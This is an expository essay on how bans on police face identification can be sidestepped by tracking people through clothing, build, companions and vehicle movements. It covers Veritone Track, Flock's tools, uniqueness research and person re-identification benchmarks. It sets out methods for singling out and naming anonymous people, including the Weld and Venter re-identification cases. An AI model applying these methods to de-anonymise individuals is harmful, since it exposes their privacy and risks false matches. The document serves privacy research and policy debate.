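# Banning an AI function when permitted features can reconstruct it: face identification, proxies and re-identification

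## Tracking people without their faces: the case and the terms

Veritone Track is a video-search program that American police use to follow a person across recordings without using the person's face. It compares people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. Veritone markets it partly to agencies that cannot use face recognition or prefer not to. Track illustrates a general problem in regulating artificial intelligence. A law or a developer's own policy can forbid one function, such as identifying people by their faces, but still allow the use of other features that together may pick out the same people. Lending has a similar problem, because a lender who may not ask about race can still ask for a postcode, which may indicate it.

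At least a dozen US states had limits on face recognition by June 2025, but there was no federal rule, according to Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025).

### What Track does

Veritone launched the program as Tracker in October 2022, using technology from Vision Semantics, a London company it had bought that August. By May 2025 the product had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities, according to James O'Donnell's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). Federal prosecutors began using it in criminal investigations in August 2024. The footage can come from security cameras, police body cameras, drones, public YouTube videos, or clips residents send from their phones and doorbells.

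Before anyone searches, the software goes through the frames and stores each human figure it finds as a separate detection. Veritone calls these figures "human-like objects". In a 2022 demonstration for financial analysts, which Veritone released as a podcast, sales engineer Ben Ha started a search from a single appearance of one person in subway station footage. The program scored the other detections by how closely they resembled that person, including hair, cap, backpack and the colours of upper and lower clothing. Ha used a confidence slider to move from likely to doubtful candidates, checked them by eye and listed the ones he accepted. Among the doubtful ones he found the same person seen from behind. He searched again from that picture and found back views that a search from the front would have missed. He then labelled the collection and sent it to Illuminate, another Veritone program,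 which showed where in each video the person appeared. An update that Veritone announced in October 2024 automatically stitches the clips into a timeline.

Ha also demonstrated a search for a person in a black suit, which returned many false matches because black suits are common in a subway station. He then searched for a more distinctively dressed woman walking beside that person, and found the person in the suit wherever she appeared. Someone in ordinary clothes can therefore still be found through a companion who is easier to identify.

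Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told O'Donnell that the vision behind Track came from asking how the company could help to identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". He said the tool also works where a face is hidden or out of shot. Jon Gacek, who runs the company's public-sector business, was less blunt. In StateScoop's *New vehicle and people tracking software doesn't need biometrics or license plates* (2024), he traced the product to police who needed to follow suspects through riots and retail thefts, and he told O'Donnell that it was a "culling tool" for finding the parts of a video that matter.

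The headline of O'Donnell's article, which describes police as "skirting" bans, goes somewhat further than his reporting. San Francisco and Oakland have near-complete bans on face recognition, and Veritone has customers in California, but O'Donnell could not establish whether any place with a ban had adopted Track. Steelberg mentioned ongoing cases that include video evidence from Track but would not name them. The evidence on record consists of the seller's intention and a sales partner's remark at the 2022 demonstration that some agencies are shy of face recognition and that Tracker gives them an option.

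Veritone's legal position is that Track uses no biometric data. Its product page, *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest*, makes that claim and also advertises "non-PII tracking" (PII is personally identifiable information). There is a real argument for this position, because laws on face recognition often refer to biometric data, which generally means lasting features of the body such as faces, gait and fingerprints, and not clothing. But Nathan Wessler, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), pointed out to O'Donnell that the term has no clear definition and that an attribute like body size is a borderline case. A Veritone spokesperson also told O'Donnell that the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users cannot search by it. Build and skin tone are lasting features of the body, so the company's claim depends on a narrow reading of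 "biometric".

The ACLU objects that none of this matters much to the person being filmed. Wessler gave the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter. Following that person across many saved video feeds, he said, is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". He also worried that because Track, unlike face recognition, doesn't need clearly visible faces, police may start searching video they previously had no reason to open. Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, called Track the first product he had seen that makes broad tracking of particular people feasible at scale.

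Wessler's equivalence holds best over a short period, because hardly anyone changes clothes during an afternoon or a demonstration. Over several weeks it depends on whether people habitually wear the same clothes, which is why he used winter as his example. Some outfits, such as Ha's black suit, distinguish nobody. Still, police often want to track someone only for an afternoon.

Steelberg said in May 2025 that Track was less than a year from running on live video. In July 2026, Intel's catalogue entry *VeritoneTrack* still described a tool for recorded video, while Veritone's annual report, filed in April 2026, mentions both recordings and "feeds". The same report warns of substantial doubt about whether the company can stay in business for another year. The practice would probably continue without Veritone. Police have searched the cameras of Flock Safety, a company best known for reading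 licence plates, for people rather than cars at least hundreds of times, with queries such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*.

### How software puts a name to a face

Track leaves out face identification, in which software first finds a face in an image, then crops and straightens it. A neural network trained on photographs of many people turns the crop into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers. Training adjusts the network so that it produces more similar templates for pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. The software then compares the new template with a gallery of stored templates, each made from a photograph of someone whose name the operator knows.

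Write $x$ for the new template and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for the gallery. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two templates:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The software returns the gallery entries for which $s(x, y_i)$ is above a threshold $t$, usually in order of score, and each entry includes a name. A higher threshold returns fewer false matches but misses more true ones. In police work, a human is supposed to check the candidates before acting on them.

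The gallery turns a resemblance into a name, and it has market value. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that Milwaukee's police department considered giving private software companies 2.5 million jail booking photographs in return for $24,000 worth of search licences. VIDIZMO, a video-analysis company, has customers enrol people in what it calls an object library. When someone on the watchlist passes a camera, their name appears on the video. *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition to Flock* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that detection shows an operator that a person is in the frame, while face recognition identifies that person.

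This is identification, which means establishing which known person someone is, usually by comparison with a list of names. In everyday use, "face recognition" also covers several other operations, and the differences matter a great deal to anyone drafting a prohibition.

Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares the face in front of it only with the owner's stored template and tests whether $s(x, y)$ clears the threshold, so it needs no list of other people.

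Linking means recognising that two records or images show the same person, whether or not anyone knows their name. The calculation can be the same as in identification, except that the $y_i$ are other unnamed images instead of labelled photographs. Linking can use faces too. The tracking product in Intel's *airaTrack*, another catalogue entry, searches for similar faces across cameras without prior enrolment, so an operator can follow a face around a building without learning whose it is. Whether a system uses faces is therefore a separate question from whether it produces names, and a rule about "face recognition" can leave it unclear which of the two it covers.

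Categorisation sorts people by their characteristics. The sample output in Axis' developer guide *AI-enriched object insights* describes one person in an image as female and aged 20 to 30, with short light-brown or blonde hair, glasses, a black shoulder bag, a white T-shirt, light blue jeans and white sneakers. It gives no name, and a great many women would match it. But descriptions like this are searchable, and a detailed enough category may contain only one person. The ACLU has warned that new AI models make it possible to query video for, say, a man in a purple shirt with a violin case, and on most days very few people in a city would fit that description.

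Track can search by category, when an operator specifies hair and shoes, and it can link, when an operator starts from a picture, as Ha did. The confidence slider he used corresponds to the threshold $t$.

Computer-vision researchers call the camera task "person re-identification", and Veritone's launch release uses the phrase for the technology it bought. The name is misleading for newcomers because the task doesn't establish who anyone is. In writing on privacy, re-identification has the stronger meaning of working out whom a nameless record or image concerns, so "linking" is the safer word for what the cameras do.

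### Where the name comes from

The named function is the capability that a prohibition mentions, in this case face identification. A permitted attribute is a feature of a person that the prohibition does not cover, such as a coat, a backpack or height. Reconstruction is obtaining the prohibited result from permitted attributes.

On its own, Track does not produce that result. At launch Veritone promised that the tool would do no face recognition "or other biometric identification that would reveal a person's identity". This fairly describes the software's output, which is a set of clips with a label that the operator types in. Ha referred to one of his subjects, a man in a yellow shirt and cap, as Brian, a name he had plainly made up.

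To name the person in a set of linked clips, somebody has to connect only one of them to a known person. Suppose the software has linked thirty clips of a man at a street protest, and in one of them he gets into a car with a readable number plate. The registration gives the police the owner's name, and if the owner was driving, they now know who appears in all thirty clips, including those that show only his back. Face identification would have needed a usable face in every clip. Linking also spreads mistakes. If four of the thirty clips show a different man in a similar jacket, the police record will wrongly attribute his movements to the car's owner.

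Police have several ways to connect a tracked person to a name. Often they already know the name. Gacek told StateScoop that users "generally know who they are" looking for and just need to find them. In those cases Track provides most of what a watchlist would, because police need to know where a named person has been. When they don't have a name, the details Track picks out can go into public alerts and photo arrays, as Government Technology reported, and a witness may identify the person. Illuminate can also be set to read number plates in the same footage.

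The police can also combine Track with face recognition. Veritone sells Track in the same suite as IDentify, a separate program that compares faces in video with databases of booking photographs and known offenders. An operator could follow someone by clothing until they face a camera, then run that frame through IDentify. A ban on face identification would block only the last step.

The parts need not come from one company. Flock's chief executive has promised never to add face recognition to its devices. Koebler found that VIDIZMO was nonetheless offering police a product to search Flock footage by face, although VIDIZMO's chief executive said the company had not yet built the export tool or run face recognition on any Flock footage. Flock itself has built a tool, OS Investigate, which is still in testing and finds people and vehicles by their patterns of movement. It can then attach names,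 addresses, relatives and phone numbers to a plate, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* (2026), which drew on an investigation by WIRED. For years Flock had told the public that its cameras could not identify individuals, which may still be strictly true of the cameras themselves.

Two questions remain open. The first is whether tracking without faces can do what the ban forbids, which would require that clothes, build and companions narrow a crowd down to one person and that software link the right clips often enough to rely on. The second is whether, if so, the law or a developer's policy should treat the substitute as the banned function. Answering yes to the first does not settle the second. A detective who notices the same red coat on two tapes has also linked a person without using the face, and few people would say that a ban on face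 recognition forbids it. Much depends on what the ban was for. Someone who supported it because false matches had led to wrongful arrests would want to know Track's error rate before deciding, while someone who supported it to stop the police from following people around a city might not need that figure.

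## How ordinary attributes add up to one person

Each attribute an observer learns about someone in a crowd, such as their clothes, build or companions, rules out the people who don't share it. The people in the population who share all the attributes known so far are called the anonymity set. When only one person remains in that set, the observer has singled them out, even without knowing their name.

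None of the attributes has to be rare. The privacy researcher Luc Rocher explained in Imperial College London's *Anonymising personal data ‘not enough to protect privacy’, shows new study* that many men in their thirties live in New York City, but far fewer of them were also born on 5 January, drive a red sports car and live with two daughters and a dog.

### Counting in bits

Information theory measures this narrowing in bits. Each bit cuts the remaining group in half, so picking one person out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. That is about 33 bits for the world's population and 16.6 for a town of 100,000. An attribute that a fraction $p$ of people share supplies $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Sex supplies about one bit, and a jacket that one person in fifty wears supplies 5.6.

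Suppose a camera records someone in that town and an officer notes seven attributes. The shares in the table are invented. The calculation treats the attributes as independent, so it multiplies the shares and adds the bits.

| Attribute learned | Share of people | Bits | Others who still match in the town | Chance that nobody else in the town matches | Others who still match among 2,000 in view |
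|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1/2 | 1.0 | 50,000 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Height band | 1/5 | 2.3 | 10,000 | 0% | 200 |
| Build | 1/4 | 2.0 | 2,500 | 0% | 50 |
| Hair | 1/20 | 4.3 | 125 | 0% | 2.5 |
| Jacket | 1/50 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.05 |
| Bag | 1/20 | 4.3 | 0.125 | 88% | 0.0025 |
| Shoes | 1/10 | 3.3 | 0.0125 | 99% | 0.00025 |

If $p$ is now the product of all the shares so far, the expected number of other matches is about $Np$. The chance that nobody else matches is $(1-p)^{N-1}$, which is very close to $e^{-Np}$.

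The jump from 8% to 88% comes from adding a bag that one person in twenty carries. The hair colour is just as common and supplies just as many bits, but 125 other people still matched after it was added. No single attribute in the list identifies the person, so it is hard to write a rule that permits the harmless attributes and forbids the rest.

An observer with $\log_2 N$ bits of information about someone should still expect one other person to match, because $Np$ equals 1. The chance that the match is unique is then $e^{-1}$, about 37%, and raising it to 99% takes another 6.6 bits.

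In this example, sex, height, build and hair supply 9.6 bits, which leaves 125 other people in the town who match. The clothes and the bag supply another 13.3 bits. The shares are made up, but research on visible traits points the same way. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* tested how well someone could match photographs to genomes through the traits that both reveal. Even when the matching method had people's actual traits, rather than guesses from a photograph, its top match was fairly seldom right. A tracking program that leaves out faces probably distinguishes people mostly by things they can take off.

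### Attributes that go together

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. The share of people with two attributes is the share with the first times the share with the second *among those who have the first*. Suppose a local college sells both the jacket and the bag, so that half the people in the jacket carry the bag. The bag then supplies one bit instead of the 4.3 in the table. An average of 1.25 other people still match, so the chance that the person is unique is 29% instead of 88%. If half of the remaining people also wear the same shoes, the chance with all seven attributes is 54% instead of 99%.

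Correlation between attributes can also make people stand out more. Latanya Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) gives examples from the 1990 census in Illinois. Most places have many residents under 65, but one Chicago ZIP code, which consisted mainly of a retirement community, had fewer than twelve. Another ZIP code had only two Black women. Sweeney concluded that nobody can predict rare combinations from how common each attribute is separately, so the combinations themselves have to be counted.

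Counts of real groups show the narrowing without any such assumption. According to *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, the Pittsburgh area has about 865,000 adults aged 20 to 49. Of these, 423,000 are women, 70,000 are women aged 25 to 29, and 6,500 are Black women aged 25 to 29. Knowing sex, age range and race therefore rules out more than 99% of the starting group, which is about seven bits of information, but still leaves thousands of people.

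The size of the starting group matters as much as the attributes. The last column of the table assumes the officer knows the person was in a station with 2,000 others during a particular hour. The four bodily attributes then leave 2.5 other people, the same number that the first five attributes left in the whole town, and adding the jacket gives a 95% chance of uniqueness. Knowing the place and hour cuts the group by a factor of fifty, exactly as the jacket does. The place and hour can also change how common each attribute is, which is why Ben Ha's search for a black suit in Veritone's demonstration went badly.

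All of this assumes that the observer records each attribute correctly. If the officer puts the person in the wrong height band, or the person takes off the jacket, the list excludes the right person and may single out someone else.

### Measuring uniqueness in real populations

Police relied on this arithmetic long before computers. In the 1880s Alphonse Bertillon, a clerk at the Paris police, began recording arrested people's height, head length, middle finger length and other measurements. He classed each measurement as small, medium or large and filed the cards by these classes, so that an officer could find the card of a repeat offender who gave a false name. A three-way split gives at most about 1.6 bits on average, so picking out one card among 100,000 would take at least eleven independent measurements. The English scientist Francis Galton objected that the measurements weren't independent,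 because tall men tend to have long limbs. His work on that problem helped lead him to the statistical idea of correlation.

In the best-known modern estimate, Sweeney calculated that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) had a combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth that was likely unique. The figure was 53% using town instead of ZIP code, and 18% using county.

Her counting rule was crude, however. For each age band in each ZIP code, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24 there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If the band had no more residents than that, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. Otherwise she counted none. The ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24, so she counted none of them. With 300 fewer, she would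 have counted them all. If birthdays were spread evenly, a little over a third of these residents would be unique in either case. A reader also questioned this threshold in a comment on Cook's *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* (2018), a blog post that estimates the same quantity by simulation.

Philippe Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) avoided the threshold. Golle took the 2000 census's count of males and females at each year of age in every ZIP code area, spread their births evenly over the year, and calculated how many people would share a birth date. He found that 63.3% of people were unique by ZIP code, sex and date of birth, and 14.8% when county replaced ZIP code. His figure for 1990 was 61%, so the ten years between censuses don't explain the difference from Sweeney's result. Golle couldn't explain the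 difference either, but suspected that the 1990 tables were too coarse. Sweeney's all-or-nothing rule probably accounts for much of it.

Golle's other figures are more useful for designing a rule. When he replaced the full date of birth with the year, the share of people who were unique by ZIP code, sex and birth date fell from 63.3% to 0.2%, and the typical person under 50 shared those details with about 200 others. Coarser data can therefore protect people a great deal, but people who aren't unique may still be in very small groups. By county, sex and full date of birth, 43.6% of the population were in groups of five or fewer, which is few enough for a detective to investigate each person.

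A few points of location data are often enough to single a person out. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Each point in a person's record gave the hour of a call and the antenna that handled it. Four points chosen at random from each record were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the data coarser helped little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would lower the share by about a fifth. The share also varies by place, and in phone data from Shenzhen four points singled out nearly 75% of people, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

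Critics replied that such results come from small datasets. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in removing identifying details from health data, estimated that four points would single out only 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. His method assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one double. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) proved that this assumption always produces the lowest possible estimate. They then tested the method on phone records of a million people. Two points singled out 86% of a sample of 200,000. From that figure, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true share was about 70%.

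Their own model estimates the share at 93% for 60 million people and four points. They also proved a lower bound of 22%, assuming that people's movements are independent of one another. Even the lower figure is far above El Emam's 1%.

The most quoted figure comes from *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019), which predicted that 99.98% of people would be unique on fifteen demographic attributes. Its statistical model estimates how common each value of an attribute is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated, so it doesn't need to assume that attributes are independent. The abstract applies the figure to Americans, but the calculation covers Massachusetts.

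Rocher and his co-authors built the model to answer the argument that a match in an incomplete dataset proves little. They imagine an insurer that publishes 1,000 anonymous records out of 100,000. An employer finds one that fits an employee, and the insurer replies that the record could be someone else's, because most customers' records were left out. The model estimates the probability that nobody else fits. When the estimate was above 95%, it was wrong about 5% of the time on US census data and about 7% of the time on average across all the datasets tested.

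The share of people who can be identified from fifteen attributes is a poor guide to the share who can be identified from a different set. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* reports that software correctly matched 94.9% of adults in a US health survey using their activity-monitor records and demographic details. When age and sex were the only demographic details, it correctly matched 32.0%.

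### How success falls as the crowd grows

Most identification techniques are tested on a few hundred or a few thousand people, but a police force might use one on a city. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) offers a way to estimate from small tests how well a technique would work on a larger population.

Their measure is correctness, written κ (kappa), the fraction of people whom a technique identifies correctly in a population of $n$. If four people share the same attributes, a guess among them is right a quarter of the time. Averaging over everyone gives

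$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|S_i|}$$

where $|S_i|$ is the size of person $i$'s anonymity set. The fractions within each set add up to 1, so κ is simply the number of distinct sets divided by the number of people. It falls as the population grows, because more and more newcomers share their attributes with somebody already there.

How fast it falls depends on how often a newcomer brings a new combination. The paper models this with a Pitman–Yor process, which builds a population one person at a time. Each newcomer either joins an existing set, with larger sets attracting more people, or starts a new one. With $n$ people already in $K$ sets, the chance of starting a new set is

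$$\frac{\alpha + dK}{n + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ and $d$ are the model's two parameters. The authors convert these into two quantities that are easier to interpret. Entropy, $h$, is the average number of bits that the attributes supply. Tail complexity, $\gamma$, describes how much of the population is spread over rare combinations. When $\gamma$ is near 0, new combinations soon run out and κ eventually collapses. When it is near 1, they keep turning up and κ falls slowly.

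The rule that 33 bits identify anyone on Earth can mislead because of the second parameter, $\gamma$. Even with an average of 40 bits, the model gives a κ for the world's population of 99% if $\gamma$ is 0 but only 45% if $\gamma$ is 1. When $\gamma$ is 1, a minority with very rare combinations raises the average, while many other people share common ones.

Two measurements are enough to fit the curve. If a technique correctly identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000, the model predicts about 21% among 10,000. A test on 1,000 people could therefore make the technique look more accurate than it would be in a larger population.

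The authors tested the method on 476 curves from data that included census records, shopping baskets, phone locations, faces and written texts. When they fitted it to a tenth of a dataset and predicted κ for the whole, the typical error was 5.1 percentage points for exact matching on fixed attributes, 3.6 for matching on a few scattered data points such as places visited, and 10.2 for machine-learning techniques such as face recognition. With a hundredth of the data, the errors ranged from 10 to 18 percentage points. With a thousandth, they ranged from 23 to 33, which is too large to be of much use.

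That matters for the paper's forecasts, which extend to 7.53 billion people. The model predicts that a Google face-recognition system would identify 62% of everyone alive from a single photograph. It also predicts that matching texts to their authors would fail for most people once the pool passed a few hundred or a thousand. The face forecast extrapolates from a test on a million faces to a population about 7,500 times larger, and the text forecast starts from only 500 authors. The face test was much larger than most of the samples behind the error figures, so its forecast may be more accurate than those figures suggest, but 62% is still a rough estimate.

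The contrast between the two techniques is probably more reliable than either worldwide figure. The techniques did about equally well among 100 people. A permitted substitute can therefore match face identification in a small group but do far worse across a city, so a small-group test can't show whether it reproduces the banned function.

In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer, the cryptographer Vanessa Teague, objected to the use of an average. Suppose a dataset includes Alice, whom anyone could recognise. Adding many people who are hard to identify lowers κ but makes Alice no harder to identify. The authors agreed that a low κ doesn't show that a dataset is safe, and added an analysis of how many people are unique. When $\gamma$ is above 0, the number of unique people keeps growing with the population even as their share shrinks. Similarly, a κ of 5% for police cameras in a city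 of a million would still mean about 50,000 correct identifications.

Teague also doubted that two parameters could capture something as complicated as a person's movements. The authors replied that a normal distribution describes heights well with two parameters, even though it ignores what people eat. Their tests support them as far as the average goes. She also made them withdraw a claim that treating people as independent draws from one distribution involved "no loss of generality". She was plainly right, because protesters who agree to wear black deliberately break that assumption.

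The other reviewer pointed out that the experiments choose at random which attributes the attacker knows. A real attacker knows whatever is available, and an officer searching video can pick a suspect's most distinctive attribute. The authors answered that their method only predicts how a given technique and set of attributes will scale, and that judging a real risk also requires a realistic account of the attacker.

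### From a unique record to a name

A record can be unique without being linked to a name. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues reported in *Unique in the shopping mall* that four purchases were enough to "uniquely reidentify" 90% of 1.1 million credit-card users. A commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objected that they had shown uniqueness and called it re-identification. The two differ because putting a name to a unique record requires a second record that contains both the name and the same attributes.

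Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. She matched the ZIP codes, birth dates and sexes with those in supposedly anonymous medical records and found the records of William Weld, the state's former governor.

Even then the match could have been wrong, since another man with the same birth date might have lived in the same ZIP code without being on the list. Rocher and his co-authors used their 2019 model to estimate a 58% chance that Weld's details were unique and a 77% chance that the match was correct. The second figure is higher because if one other man shared those details, a guess would still be right half the time. If the medical records had also shown that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

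In a later experiment, Sweeney's team looked at 1,130 volunteers who had shared their DNA data through the Personal Genome Project. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of them had given their ZIP code, date of birth and sex, and that the team named 241 of those (42%) using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames. The 42% is well below Golle's 63% for uniqueness, presumably in part because some people with a unique combination of these attributes don't appear in any public list.

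The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argued that the result was not a case against removing identifying details in general. Golle's figures partly support this, because the volunteers had given their full dates of birth. If they had given only the year, almost all of them would have shared the same details with other people.

An attacker can also reach the second record in stages. *Using game theory to thwart multistage privacy intrusions when sharing data* describes the case of Craig Venter, a geneticist who published his own genome. About 157,681 people shared his birth year, state and sex, so singling him out would take more than 17 further bits of information. An attacker could infer his surname by comparing markers in the genome with a genealogy database, then enter it with the other three details into a commercial people-search service.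 That search returned two records, one of them Venter's.

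## How well machines re-identify people without a face

A program can miss someone even if they are the only person in a station with a certain coat and bag, because one camera may record the coat as black and the next as navy. How well a machine can identify someone from what makes them unique depends on the trace they leave, which may be a picture of their body, a record of where their car went, or something they wrote.

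### Pictures of the body

Person re-identification software compares a query image, usually a crop of one person from a video frame, with a gallery of crops from other cameras. A neural network turns each crop into a vector, much as face software turns a face into a template, and the software returns the gallery crops whose vectors are nearest to the query's.

The network learns from crops labelled with the person's identity, and often with the outfit and camera too. Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026), in *MINER*, concentrate the training on difficult cases. Each batch favours different people who look alike, and for each person it favours pairs of outfits that look as different as possible. Write $S_{ij}$ for the similarity between query image $i$ and gallery image $j$, and $P_i$ for the $n$ gallery images that show the same person as the query. The training penalty for that query is

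$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in P_i}\log\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}}$$

The penalty shrinks as pictures of the right person score higher than pictures of everyone else in the batch. The network therefore learns to ignore what changes with a person's outfit and to use what distinguishes that person from people who look similar.

Researchers usually report two measures. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the first result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also takes into account how high the other pictures of that person appear. If the gallery holds $R$ pictures of the person, and the $k$-th of them to appear is at position $r_k$ in the results, the average precision for that query is

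$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

and mAP is the mean over all queries. Suppose there are four pictures of the person and the software places them 1st, 3rd, 10th and 50th. Rank-1 counts this as a complete success, but the average precision is only 51%. An officer who needs one more sighting cares about rank-1. An officer reconstructing someone's day should look at mAP, because a low value means that many sightings are buried among pictures of strangers.

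Current systems re-identify people very well when their clothes stay the same. ReID-R, the model in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026), ranked the right person first for 96.5% of queries on Market-1501, a standard benchmark, with a mean average precision of 92.5%. Market-1501's images come from six cameras outside a supermarket on a Chinese university campus, and its test covers 750 people. On MSMT17, which has 15 cameras, about 3,000 people in the test and more varied weather, the model ranked the right person first for 86.8% of queries.

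That difference grows quickly when an operator follows someone across a site. Suppose she accepts the top result at each new camera and searches again from there. If the errors are independent, she will still have the right person after ten steps 70% of the time at 96.5% accuracy, but only 24% at 86.8%.

### What happens when people change clothes

Much of this performance comes from clothing. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most effective cue when people keep the same outfit. On PRCC, a benchmark in which people change outfits, ReID-R's mAP was 46.2%, about half its score on Market-1501, even though PRCC's test has only 71 people to tell apart. The paper still reports this as an improvement over IRM, the strongest rival it discusses. ReID-R's rank-1 accuracy was 90.2% on VC-Clothes, another benchmark with outfit changes, but the people in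 VC-Clothes are video game characters, and rank-1 is a more forgiving measure than mAP.

Specialised training helps models re-identify people who have changed outfits. MINER improved existing models on four benchmarks for this task, but Nir and colleagues still describe it as an open problem.

Training a network to ignore clothes also makes it worse at finding people who haven't changed, so developers have tended to build one model for each case. Police often don't know whether a suspect has changed. Xiao and colleagues try to cover both cases with a single model, which learns separate representations of each person and each outfit. When clothes may have changed, the training target for a person is the average over all their outfits, which reduces the influence of any one outfit and keeps what they have in common. When nobody knows whether the person has changed, the operator leaves out the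 instruction about clothes. Xiao and colleagues report gains in mean average precision of up to 9.2% over earlier methods for people in the same clothes.

A model that recognizes people after they change clothes has to rely on lasting traits, such as body shape. Veritone says Track uses no biometric data, a claim that would be much harder to defend for such a model.

The benchmark scores also don't measure how well software re-identifies people without a face, because the image crops include the head. Some methods for re-identifying people who have changed clothes deliberately combine face and body features. A developer who had to comply with a face ban would need to blur the heads and measure again. Accuracy would probably drop only slightly when clothes stay the same, because faces in these crops are often tiny, and more when clothes change.

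### Gait, distance and written descriptions

Gait recognition is one way to identify people without relying on their faces or clothes. The software typically extracts a person's silhouette from each frame of a walk and condenses the sequence into a template of their shape and movement. Researchers have also tried using skeletons, three-dimensional body shape and radio signals. A long coat or a heavy bag alters the silhouette, and gait systems do better on laboratory recordings than on street footage. Rules about biometric data are also likely to cover gait.

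IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the BRIAR programme to recognise people from hundreds of metres away or from drones. At that distance a face may cover only a few blurred pixels, so BRIAR's systems combine it with gait and body shape. Their overall accuracy therefore does not show how well gait and body shape identify people without the face.

Police can also search by typing a description. Flock announced such a feature in August 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported that it finds a few dozen relevant images within seconds. Models such as CLIP make this possible. They learn from captioned pictures to represent text and images as vectors in the same space, so a sentence can replace the query photograph. But a sentence usually supplies far fewer bits than a photograph, so it is most useful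 for producing a shortlist. An operator can then pick a picture from the shortlist and use it to start a more precise search.

### Errors in the field and the person wrongly picked

Tests like Market-1501 make these systems look more reliable than they would be in practice, because every query has a true match in the gallery. A real suspect may never have walked past the cameras, and the software will still return the people who look most like them unless a threshold removes them. The number of false candidates also grows with the crowd. If a system wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand, it will return about two strangers from 2,000 people in a station, whom an operator can check by eye. In a town of 100,000, it will return about a hundred strangers and at most one correct match.

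Changes in light, viewpoint and posture cause further errors. *Thinking Before Matching* shows an example in poor light in which a comparison model ranked the dark silhouette of a different person on a bicycle first. Settings that suit one set of cameras may not suit another. With the same limit on images per batch, MINER's model learned best from 5 people with 17 images each on PRCC, but from 21 people with 4 images each on a dataset of celebrities. This finding concerns training, but it suggests that a police force shouldn't assume a vendor's accuracy figure will hold with its own cameras.

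A false match can put an innocent person in custody. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and held him for about thirty hours after face recognition wrongly linked him to a shop theft. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on the shop's video had picked him out of a set of photographs, so the confirmation relied on the same footage as the false match.

Matching by clothes carries the same danger, perhaps in a worse form. An officer who checks whether two clips show the same person will look at the jacket and the build, the same features that produced the match. The check catches crude mistakes but may miss a stranger in a similar jacket.

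### Movement: searching for people by how they drive

A car's number plate lets police avoid most of these matching problems, and Flock's OS Investigate uses it. WIRED reporters reconstructed the tool from files that Flock's login pages exposed, according to The Next Web. Gizmodo reported in *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* that the files included 69 prewritten prompts, which officers can edit. Nineteen of the prompts that WIRED examined concern patterns, and fourteen require no plate, name or physical description. An officer supplies a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the tool returns the people or vehicles that fit.

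One prompt is a search for the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days, to identify possible witnesses. Another is a search for vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. A third is a request to map the homes of people arrested more than twice in two years and give a detailed profile of three of them. The tool filters out buses, trailers and company vans, which leaves mostly private cars.

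Flock was already selling simpler versions of this. The ACLU describes a "Convoy Search" for vehicles that often appear together, and a search for vehicles seen in several places. It objects that such tools use the camera network to generate suspicion, when police should need suspicion before they search.

Police can use OS Investigate without a particular person in mind. They can find cars that behave in a certain way and then get the names, because the tool can link plates to commercial identity databases. With face recognition, they normally start with a picture of somebody and want the name. A plate identifies a vehicle almost perfectly, so matching plates involves little of the uncertainty of comparing coats.

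The uncertainty is in the inferences, because someone other than the owner may have been driving and the pattern may mean nothing. Suppose 2,000 private cars in a town fit the prompt about three shops in three days, and ten of them belong to shoplifters. Even if the tool named every owner correctly, 99.5% of the people on the list would be innocent. Similarly, the cars seen most often in a neighbourhood will mostly belong to people who live or work there.

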